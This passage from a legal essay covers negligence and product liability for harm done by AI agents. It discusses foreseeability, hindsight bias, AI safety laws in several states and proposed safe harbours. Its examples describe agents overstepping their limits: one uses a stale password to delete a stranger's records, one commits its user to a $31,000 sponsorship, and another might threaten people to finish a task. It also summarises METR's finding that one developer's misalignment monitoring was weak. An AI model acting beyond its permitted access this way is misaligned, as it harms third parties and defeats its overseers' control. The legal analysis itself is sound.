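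The middle description fits the risk standard best, but it doesn't settle every case. If the deleted records controlled the temperature of a cold store and somebody later ate spoiled food, juries might disagree about whether this was an ordinary result of altering the wrong system or a different kind of harm. The answer also depends on which precaution the victim says was missing. If the developer's only carelessness was storing its customers' card numbers insecurely, it created a risk of theft, which doesn't include the deletion of records.

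### Predicting a rate and predicting an event

Each of the year's million tasks had a 0.0002% chance of harming an outsider, so the chance of at least one such accident was about 86%, and the developer knew enough to plan for two. The developer might reply that it could not have predicted this accident under any description, since nothing distinguished the task that went wrong from the other 999,999. That is true of the single event, but the developer could still predict that at least one accident was likely during the year.

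Negligence law is concerned with how often harm is likely to occur, not with whether the defendant could predict a particular accident. The Hand formula uses the probability of harm, and a driver who speeds past a school can be negligent without knowing which child will step into the road. If having no warning of the particular accident were a defense, a developer could escape liability for every accident in a series it had forecast.

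However, knowing the rate doesn't make a developer liable either. A company that builds a skyscraper can be fairly sure somebody will get hurt, but it isn't negligent if it takes reasonable care, and courts don't treat it as having intended the injury. Similarly, the developer that installs the permission check can forecast one $1 million loss a year, but under negligence law the victim bears that loss. Some people favor making the developer pay regardless of fault, partly because predictable losses are easy to insure.

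A measured rate also covers only the failures that testers counted. A rate of 1 in 500,000 for unauthorised changes to servers does not measure how often the agent might threaten a stranger to get its task done, and the developer may not know that this second kind of harm exists.

### Abungu's argument from design choices

Many legal scholars think that AI strains the whole idea of foreseeability. Abungu cites Yavar Bathaee, who asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if the people who built it can't. Abungu thinks that this lets developers off too easily. The argument has five premises:

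1. Engineers choose what to leave out when they define a problem. Someone designing a coffee machine takes water and beans as given and ignores where they come from. Abungu takes this example from a paper by Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, and calls such decisions "abstraction choices".
2. Developers chose designs that nobody can readily interpret. They could have used simple decision trees or written rules, but large neural networks are more accurate and can do more.
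3. Developers also chose to make agents autonomous. In reinforcement learning, for example, they specify a reward and let the model find its own way of earning it, which means giving up the ability to say how it will handle every situation.
4. A defendant shouldn't benefit from a difficulty that it created. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the plaintiff's direction and he couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his.
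5. Tort law gives more protection to people's bodies than to their money.

Abungu concludes that courts should relax the foreseeability requirement for people injured by agents, and should do it at the duty stage, where judges can end a case before a jury hears it. Judges would treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's agent as foreseeable. Juries would still decide breach and proximate cause as they do now.

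Abungu illustrates the proposal with a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state that examines each case closely, the developer might get the claim dismissed by arguing that nobody could have anticipated this particular interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Under Abungu's rule, the claim would go ahead, but the developer could still win by showing that it had designed and tested the agent carefully.

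The proposal is deliberately limited to American negligence claims against developers for personal injury involving agents that plan and carry out several steps themselves or that write and run their own code without human prompting. The company in the example lost records, which is not a personal injury, so the proposal would not help it.

The weakest point in Abungu's argument is the claim that opacity is a choice. Abungu considers the objection that unpredictability is built into the technology, because capabilities emerge unexpectedly as models grow and designers can know only so much in advance. Abungu replies that engineers could reduce the problem by making their choices more thoughtfully. Perhaps they could, but nobody has built an agent from decision trees that can repair an unfamiliar server, so developers had to choose between an unpredictable agent and no such agent. Releasing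 an unpredictable product is still a decision, so the argument holds in that form, but it then seems more like a reason to make developers pay regardless of fault than a reason to call the harm foreseeable.

Developers have two stronger replies. They might point to their spending on interpretability research, but Abungu answers that this research is meant to repair a problem they had already accepted for the sake of performance. They might also say that the whole industry builds models this way, but following industry practice is not a complete defence in negligence law.

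Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object on principle to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries is unreasonably burdensome and won't produce more precautions, since nobody can guard against what they can't foresee. Abungu responds that juries would still consider foreseeability later in the case, and that a developer worried about unknown failures can take general precautions, such as using a more transparent model. The permission check is another, because it limits the damage from many failures that nobody has thought of.

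The proposal would probably have a modest effect, because many states already presume a duty and Choi found that defendants seldom contest it. It would matter most in states where judges often dismiss claims at this stage. Kentucky was one such state until its courts moved to a broader approach, partly because judges had been ending too many cases in favour of defendants.

### How general the test should be

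Gabriel Weil would apply a broad test at the proximate cause stage. As Abungu summarises his view, developers should be liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm.

Lior reaches a similar conclusion by sorting AI harms into three groups. She thinks deliberate misuse and ordinary malfunctions raise few problems of foreseeability. Misalignment is harder, because experts warn about it constantly but can't say what form the next case will take. Lior argues that courts should describe misalignment in general terms, since companies know the problem comes with the technology and sell the technology anyway. Otherwise companies could use misalignment to avoid liability altogether, and the law would give them no reason to prevent it.

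Her argument from fairness is persuasive up to a point. A company that knows its product sometimes pursues the wrong aim shouldn't be able to claim that it couldn't have foreseen this. But "the agent was misaligned" is nearly as broad as "an agent damaged an outsider". If such a broad description is always enough, proximate cause excludes nothing, and breach becomes the only limit on a developer's liability. A court can avoid this by using the middle level of description, which still doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's exact steps.

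*Acting with AI* accepts that generalised foreseeability can help to establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but argues that it can't divide fault among several parties. In one of its cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing about $31,000. Both he and the developer could have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions. The same is true of the developer and the customer in the server example, so a court can't use foreseeability to decide how much of the $1 million each should pay.

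### How a failure becomes foreseeable

Courts judge foreseeability by what people could have known at the time, so the same kind of accident can be unforeseeable one year and foreseeable the next. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients had been paralysed in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in glass ampoules. The court found that the hospital was not negligent, because the danger was not generally known in 1947. By the time of the trial, a textbook had warned about it, so a hospital that made the same mistake then would have had no such excuse.

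*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes early cases in which lawyers filed court documents citing precedents invented by AI and said they had been unaware that a chatbot could make things up. Since 2024, the American Bar Association and several state bodies have told lawyers to understand the limits of these tools before using them, and that excuse is now much less convincing.

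Restrepo and colleagues also offer a technical reason to call such inventions foreseeable. In a simplified mathematical model of one part of a language model, they can calculate the point at which the output switches from accurate to invented. This adds less to the case for foreseeability than the published guidance does, since a lawyer who has read the official warnings already knows that citations need checking. Real models are also vastly more complicated than the one they analysed, and a process can follow fixed rules and still be unpredictable to the person using it, as the weather is.

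Under the Hand formula, new information can turn a reasonable decision into a negligent one. Suppose that in one year no one has reported an agent altering a stranger's server, and careful testing suggests that it would happen once in ten years. The permission check would prevent an average of $50,000 of harm a year, so a developer can reasonably decline to spend $0.5 million on it. The following year, several companies report such incidents, and a sensible estimate rises to two a year. The check would now prevent $1 million of harm a year, so leaving it out is negligent, even if the resulting accident is identical to one that may have been excusable the year before.

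This change is well under way for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance described specification gaming in 2026, and reports about the gym and Hugging Face incidents reached a wide audience that summer. A developer can hardly claim in December 2026 that it did not know an agent might exploit a security flaw to finish a task. Developers may also have their own warnings, since a near miss in a company's private logs counts as something it knew, even if nobody else did.

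Which harms a published incident makes foreseeable depends on how the incident is described. The gym incident was a warning that agents may interfere with other people's bookings, but it is a matter of judgment whether it was also a warning that they may delete other people's records.

### Judging the past after the accident

Juries are supposed to judge foreseeability from the defendant's position before the accident, but they already know that it happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how much difference this makes. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates half an hour of recorded evidence, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. Keeping an operator on duty over the winter would cost the city $100,000 a year and prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood is above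 10%.

One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, and only 24% wanted to hire an operator. A second group heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 58% found the city liable. A third group also heard the trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and told them to think about how events might have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, and 56% of this group found the city liable.

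The participants were students who decided alone, and the researchers gave them no instruction about the burden of proof. A trial, unlike a planning hearing, may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. Still, the difference was large. If jurors behave like these students, a developer could make a choice that three quarters of them would have made and that more than half would later call negligent.

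Later research mostly supports the finding. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants in total. The first was about a farmer who skipped flood protection for her workers' lodgings. People who read that a flood had killed a worker and his two children thought a flood had been more likely, and the farmer more negligent, than people who read that the river stayed low. The difference was much smaller when the same people judged both endings, which suggests that they didn't think the outcome should matter. Asking participants to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome, or to imagine other outcomes, reduced the bias somewhat. Having an expert tell them what the probability had been beforehand worked best. This would be harder to do for harms caused by AI agents, since experts may disagree about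 the probability by a factor of ten.

Professional judges are also prone to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment on a criminal case, in which judges who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The evidence is mixed, though. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that one attempt to repeat the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's original 1975 study of hindsight, with 890 participants, succeeded and two others failed.

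*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, points out that an outcome can be real evidence of how likely it was. Suppose experts thought it equally likely that an agent would damage an outsider once in 500,000 tasks or once in 50,000, and it did so within its first 10,000 tasks. The higher rate is now about nine times as likely as the lower one. This is evidence about the true rate, but the jury has to decide what the developer should have known. Even at the higher rate, 10,000 tests before release had an 82% chance of finding nothing. A jury could reasonably conclude that the agent was more dangerous than the developer thought and that the developer had no good way to find out.

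### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, bars one version of the "nobody could have known" argument. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Unlike Abungu's proposal, the law isn't limited to personal injury.

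Under the law, defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly or wholly at fault. In the server case, the developer could not escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen an agent doing this, or that the customer was careless to leave an old password in its notes.

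An earlier version of the bill did not spell out these exceptions. The trade group TechNet feared that it would create strict liability, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's May analysis, *AB 316* (2025). The committee replied that the bill didn't change the basis of liability and only removed a theoretical defence, which no one appeared to have used in California. But it quoted another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The Senate amended the bill in September to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, and the final text expressly protects evidence about foreseeability.

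The banned argument and the permitted one may be hard to tell apart in practice, because "the agent did it by itself" and "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do it" will often rest on the same facts. The law probably matters most when a careless developer claims that the agent's independent decision broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm, since a careful developer has a defence without that argument.

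## The documented safety process as evidence and as a legal defence

A careful developer still has to persuade a jury that it was careful, and most of its evidence will be documents. OpenAI has already defended itself this way. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued the company in August 2025, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. In its answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly before and after release, that the model had passed tests about users' mental health, and that the scores were public. The estate alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google, and that its chief executive had overruled staff who wanted more time. The company's records matter to both sides because they disagree about the same safety process.

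### What records can and can't prove

In the invented example, the developer's file would include a threat model that lists logging in to the wrong machine as a risk, the results of 10,000 test tasks, a signed memo giving the reasons for release, and the agent's logs. If these documents are genuine and dated, they prove that staff considered the risk, ran the tests and thought about the decision. Without them, the jury would have to rely on the memories of employees who already know about the accident. A dated estimate also gives the jury some protection against hindsight, because it shows how large the developer thought the risk was before the accident.

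The same file doesn't prove that the process was good enough. An agent can easily pass all 10,000 tests and still fail ten times as often as the developer believed. A threat model with forty entries can omit the threat that caused the harm.

A written procedure also doesn't prove that anyone followed it, so a victim's lawyer will ask for the logs as well as the policy. Suppose another developer's policy requires a person to approve every action outside the customer's systems, and the logs show one employee approving 400 actions in an hour. That is an average of nine seconds each, which is hardly enough time to read the request.

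American rules of evidence make a company's documents easier to use against it than for it. A victim can normally show the jury anything the company's own staff wrote about the matter. To use the same papers as proof that a test took place, the company must usually show that staff made the record at the time, as a regular part of their work. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railway use its train driver's account of a collision, because the railway had taken the statement mainly for litigation. Test results that engineers used to decide on a release should qualify easily, but a memo written after the accident to justify the release might not.

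Missing records can also weaken a company's defence. If a company deliberately deletes logs that it should have kept for a lawsuit, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the logs were unfavourable to the company. European Union courts can go further and presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.

### Custom, voluntary standards and statutes

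A developer will often argue that its process matched what the rest of the industry did. Judge Learned Hand rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard radio warnings and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Hand found that only one towing company generally supplied its tugs with radios, but he still held the tugs' owner liable because a receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

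Courts still follow this approach. A jury may treat compliance with custom as evidence of care and departure from it as evidence of carelessness, but neither is decisive. Custom deserves some weight because many companies have had to solve the same problem, and a precaution that none of them uses may be impractical. It deserves less when the people at risk aren't customers. Barge owners could at least choose a towing company that had radios, but the company that lost its records in the example couldn't choose a developer with a permission check, so competition gave developers little reason to install one.

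The largest AI companies now customarily publish safety frameworks. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly describes this as an industry best practice but states that not every developer reports enough to protect the public. A large developer without a framework would therefore have to explain why, but having one would show only that it did what its competitors do.

Voluntary standards work in much the same way. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. It groups the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. A developer can cite it to show that its process had the right parts, and a victim's expert can use it to identify a missing one. However, the framework doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so a developer could follow it and release an agent that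 damages a stranger's property once in 500,000 tasks or once in 5,000.

In most American states, a defendant that violates a safety statute without an excuse is automatically negligent if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. Illinois courts instead treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence, which the defendant can try to rebut. The victim must still prove that the violation caused the harm, which is hard when the violation is a failure to publish a document. Obeying a statute is usually only evidence of care, because legislatures tend to set minimum requirements.

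### How a good record helps the victim

A developer's threat model can also be strong evidence for the victim. If staff wrote that the agent might log in to the wrong machine, the developer can't argue that nobody could have foreseen it. If the developer then did too little about the risk, the document may also help the victim win punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish and generally require something like conscious disregard of a known danger. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer would be especially exposed if it defended a release by saying it knew of a serious risk but couldn't reduce it. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise decide that releasing the agent was itself negligent.

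The economist Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to companies that have weighed cost against safety. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he gave nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service written accounts of a car company whose design had led to deaths. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save. The analysis didn't protect the company, even when the safer design would have cost more than its benefits were worth. Participants also made larger awards against companies that had put a higher dollar value on a life.

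That last result would discourage safety. A company that values a life at $1 million will reject a fix that costs $3 million for each life saved, while a company that values a life at $5 million will install it. Viscusi's participants tended to punish the second company more, perhaps because the larger figure gave them a higher starting point for the award. The participants read short scenarios and didn't deliberate as a real jury would, and an agent that deletes files may provoke less anger than a car that kills people. But the finding fits the Pinto case, and a lawyer advising an AI developer would worry about a memo that compares $3 million for human approval with $0.75 million of damage to strangers.

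Ramakrishnan worries that tort law discourages developers from learning about risks. A company that investigates can point to its diligence, but it also creates evidence that its product causes harm and that the company knew. He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators can require those industries to test and report, while the public depends on a few AI companies for most of what it knows about the most advanced models. The fear of creating evidence can even push developers towards the more dangerous way of releasing a model. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, victims of a cyberattack may be able to use its logs to prove that the attacker used the model, but a developer that lets anyone download the model has no such logs.

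A company that expects lawsuits has reasons to test as well as reasons not to, because a developer with no records looks careless. Ramakrishnan himself notes that a company's lawyers can argue for more testing as protection against a ruinous negligence verdict. They could not make that argument if the company had to pay regardless of how careful it had been.

Some people would respond by making developers pay regardless of fault, so that evidence of carelessness no longer mattered. Ramakrishnan thinks this would help only partly. Jurors would still use the documents to set punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that the product had caused an injury would also hurt the company more, because the victim would have to prove little else.

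Lawmakers could instead prevent developers' risk assessments from being used against them in court. US federal courts already refuse to admit repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. Congress has also made the National Transportation Safety Board's official reports on plane crashes inadmissible in damages suits. A similar rule here would encourage candour, but it would take away the evidence that victims of a careless developer most need.

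Ramakrishnan would consider imposing extra damages, on top of compensation, on a developer that loses a lawsuit and never took reasonable steps to discover the harm or never hired competent independent investigators. He would also consider making its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that even these measures would fully offset the incentive to avoid finding out about harm, which is partly why he also favours regulation.

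### When the accident counts against the record

Victims can sometimes use the accident itself as evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man walking below. He couldn't say what the warehouse staff had done wrong. The English court let his claim succeed, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

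Older American versions of the rule require the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan finds this requirement unhelpful for AI, since a developer's degree of control over a model doesn't show much about whether the developer was careless. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the test is whether this type of accident ordinarily happens because people in the defendant's position were negligent, which depends on how common carelessness is.

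Suppose five developers each run a million tasks a year with similar agents. Four use a permission check and cause an average of one accident each a year. The fifth doesn't use one and causes an average of two. The careless developer therefore causes only two of the six accidents, so an accident alone doesn't make negligence more likely than not. If four of the five had left out the check instead, they would cause eight of the nine accidents, and an accident would be strong evidence of negligence. As good practice spreads, accidents become weaker evidence of negligence, even though each careless developer is just as dangerous as before.

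Ramakrishnan proposes a more specific rule for AI, borrowed from product liability, where many states let a jury infer that a product was defective when it plainly malfunctioned. He would let juries in negligence cases infer a lack of care when a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it, or when it violates a clear expectation of safety held by its user or third parties.

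In the server accident, the agent mistook a stranger's records for duplicates, so a human who made the same mistake might not have had criminal intent. But no company expects a stranger's agent to log in and delete its records, so the second test would probably apply. The company could then take its case to the jury without an expert witness to explain which precaution was missing. The developer could answer with its safety records, and the jury could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, in which the developer would need good records because it would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

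Ramakrishnan's best argument for the rule is that victims may struggle to find experts. Most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them or used to, and independent testers depend on those companies for access. One objection is that victims who can win by pointing to the malfunction will have less reason to search a developer's files, so the public will learn less about dangerous practices. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make someone with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits everyone else. He adds that victims will investigate anyway to seek punitive damages, as the complaints against OpenAI suggest.

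The rule works well when a chatbot urges a teenager towards suicide, because few people would believe the developer had done everything it should. It is less reliable for rare accidents with agents. When four of the five developers in the example are careful, two thirds of the accidents would come from those four. A jury that inferred negligence from every malfunction would usually be wrong, so it would need to take the developer's records seriously.

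### What counts as a reasonable process in late 2026

Until recently, developers decided for themselves what their safety documents should contain. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws on this. The main duties in all three states fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the combined result a de facto national standard, because these developers operate in all three states.

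| State | Number of people killed or seriously injured in a covered catastrophe | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 50 | 15 days | No |
| New York | 100 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois | More than 50 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 |

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the main duties begin a year later. The act requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it reviews those measures before release, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles incidents. It must also cover models used only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can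 face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The annual audit checks whether the developer's practice matches its written policy. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

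An audit like this is much better evidence that a developer followed its process than the developer's own word. It is weaker evidence that the process was good enough, because the law lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the substance to the developer. A company that sets a lax threshold and sticks to it could therefore pass the audit.

The law would also do little for the victim in the example. It covers catastrophes that harm more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, so a court might well decide that the legislature wasn't trying to prevent a $1 million server accident. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties. But the law preserves existing rights to sue, so a victim could still use a published audit report as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

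The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. Once published, those standards will probably appear in negligence cases, where either side can use them as evidence of reasonable practice.

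Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider can learn from examining a documented process. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the company's February 2026 report on the risk of AI systems automating AI research. It later updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of a newer and much longer report, at 186 pages. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low.

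METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

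A court could conclude from this that a safety report can be right even when the process behind it is too weak to support its conclusion, so a developer hasn't shown that it was careful just because its agents have caused no harm. The court could also conclude that the published file may look better than the full one. METR saw the withheld examples because Anthropic cooperated, whereas a victim who sues can ask a judge to order disclosure. METR has ties to the industry, though the October review was still sharply critical. Ramakrishnan points out that several of METR's employees used to work at leading AI companies, and that testers like METR rely on those companies for access.

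### Illinois's proposed safe harbour

Under a safe harbour, a documented process would protect the developer from some or all liability, rather than just being evidence that a jury can weigh. In February 2026, state senator Bill Cunningham introduced such a bill in Illinois, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*.

The bill applied to "critical harms", which were events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The model had to have used more than 10^26 operations in training or cost more than $100 million in computing.

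A developer would not be liable for such harm if it met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely negligent would keep its protection.
- It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security, monitoring and rules for reassessing a model. The bill set no minimum quality for any of these.
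- It published a transparency report at release, with a summary of the test results and of the steps taken to address any risks. The developer could redact both documents to protect trade secrets and security.

The bill waived the publication requirements for a model if the developer didn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The Act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

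The requirement to follow the protocol applied only to the period before release. A developer could promise to monitor its agents, neglect to do so once they were in use, and still claim protection unless the neglect was reckless.

The threshold produced another odd result. If a negligent developer's agent broke into other companies' systems and destroyed $900 million of property, the developer could owe the full amount, but if the agent destroyed $1.1 billion, the developer would owe nothing. Liability is already a weak deterrent to disasters big enough to bankrupt a company, and the bill would have removed most of its remaining deterrent effect.

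OpenAI supported the bill. According to PPC Land (2026), Caitlin Niedermeyer of the company's global affairs team testified that inconsistent state rules could create friction without improving safety, and a spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Lior told Munis that intent or recklessness is an unusual test for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil called the publication requirement very weak given that it offered almost total protection. Even Cunningham said the final version was highly unlikely to include sweeping relief from liability.

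By May, OpenAI had changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported Niedermeyer's written testimony that the company did not support the safe harbour. She said it had backed the bill because it contributed to consistent national rules, and that some people had taken its silence on the liability provision as an endorsement. Her account is hard to reconcile with the bill, since protection from liability was its central provision and Cunningham had called it an OpenAI initiative. The company joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which includes audits but no safe harbour. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate sent the earlier bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22, and no further action followed.

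### The RISE Act and Dean Ball's proposals

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, proposed a narrower federal safe harbour in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. A developer would have to publish technical documents about the model, including the instructions that shape its behaviour, and tell professionals about its limits and known failures. It would have to update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. A developer that acted recklessly or engaged in deliberate misconduct would lose the protection.

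The bill's rationale is that a doctor who knows how a tool fails is well placed to catch its mistakes. A patient injured by a careless doctor could still sue the doctor, but a patient whose doctor had used the tool carefully might recover nothing. The bill wouldn't help the developer in the server example, because the customer wasn't providing a professional service and the victim was a stranger. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

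Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a different plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. An organisation could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its rules, and the government could revoke the licence of an organisation that ignored violations.

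Ball's plan has an enforcement mechanism that SB 3444 lacked, and experts could update the standards without waiting for a legislature. The main danger is that developers would choose the most lenient organisation, just as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could shop around for favourable credit ratings. The protection also covers only misuse, so a developer would remain liable when its agent misinterpreted an innocent request. *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, an article on the California State Senate's website, reports Ball's later view that a broader proposal, a federal standard shielding developers from most liability, would be the easiest for the companies to agree on. It also describes a Californian bill for voluntary review panels, which resemble the licensed organisations in Ball's plan.

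### Designing a better safe harbour

The best argument for a safe harbour is that negligence law gives developers very little certainty. Nobody knows the true failure rate, and a jury that knows about the accident may condemn a choice that most people would have made beforehand, as happened in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment. If a developer knows in advance which steps will protect it, it can spend money on them instead of on lawyers. A safe harbour also gives companies that have ignored voluntary standards a reason to adopt them, and it removes the fear that writing down a risk will lead to a huge damages award.

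The best argument against a safe harbour is that developers will do only what earns the protection. If publishing a protocol is enough, a company could qualify with a well-written document even if its safety work is poor. Even a demanding standard goes out of date. Suppose the law protects any developer that installs the permission check, and a year later someone discovers the partial review described earlier, which costs $0.3 million and prevents $0.5 million of harm. Under negligence law, a developer that skipped the review would have to pay for the harm it could have prevented, but the safe harbour would remove that liability. In effect, it would override *The T.J. Hooper* and let an industry fall behind without penalty. According to PPC Land, Weil told Politico that scientists know reasonably well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no comparable agreement about AI. Writing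 any current list of precautions into law is therefore risky.

Some designs avoid much of this. Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies a defence in data-breach lawsuits if they maintain a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity. When the framework changes, they have a year to update their programme. A company has to prove that it ran the programme, so a document alone isn't enough. An AI law could copy this and add an independent audit like the one in Illinois.

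Lawmakers could also make the protection a presumption that victims can rebut. Courts would presume that an audited developer was not liable unless the victim proved that it had ignored a precaution plainly worth its cost. Developers would have less certainty, since a jury might still decide the case, but they would still face pressure to adopt better methods.

Another way to encourage audits is to charge extra damages to companies that don't have them, as Ramakrishnan proposes. This wouldn't reduce anyone's compensation. Suppose a developer's carelessness causes one $1 million loss a year, and an annual audit would cost $400,000. For simplicity, assume that the audit itself doesn't prevent any losses.

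| Rule | Developer's yearly cost with an audit | Without an audit | Compensation from an audited developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for audited developers | $0.4 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Extra $1 million in damages for unaudited developers | $1.4 million | $2 million | $1 million |

Under either rule, the developer saves $0.6 million by having the audit, but the victim of an audited developer gets paid only under the second. Developers would prefer the first, and they might argue that the higher cost of the second would keep some useful agents off the market.

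One compromise would protect audited developers only from punitive damages. A company that recorded a risk honestly and made a defensible decision would no longer need to fear the reaction that Viscusi found, while a victim who proved negligence would still receive full compensation. The compromise would not help the victim of a developer that had been careful, because that victim has no negligence claim with or without a safe harbour.

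## Defect: what product liability judges instead of conduct

A victim who can't prove that the developer was careless may still be able to prove that its agent was defective. In a product liability case, the court considers whether the product was as safe as it should have been, and a careful company can still sell an unsafe product. The developer's threat model, test results and release memo should therefore matter much less than they do in negligence. In practice, American courts often still consider the developer's care when they decide what counts as a defective design.

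The modern American rule comes from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was shaping a piece of wood on a home power tool when the wood flew out and hit him in the forehead. The California Supreme Court held the toolmaker liable without proof of negligence, so that manufacturers, rather than the people injured, would bear the cost of injuries from defective products. Courts soon extended the rule to bystanders, as the Florida Supreme Court did in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976). The company that lost its records in the example can therefore bring a claim even though it never bought or used the agent, provided the court treats its records as property.

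### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

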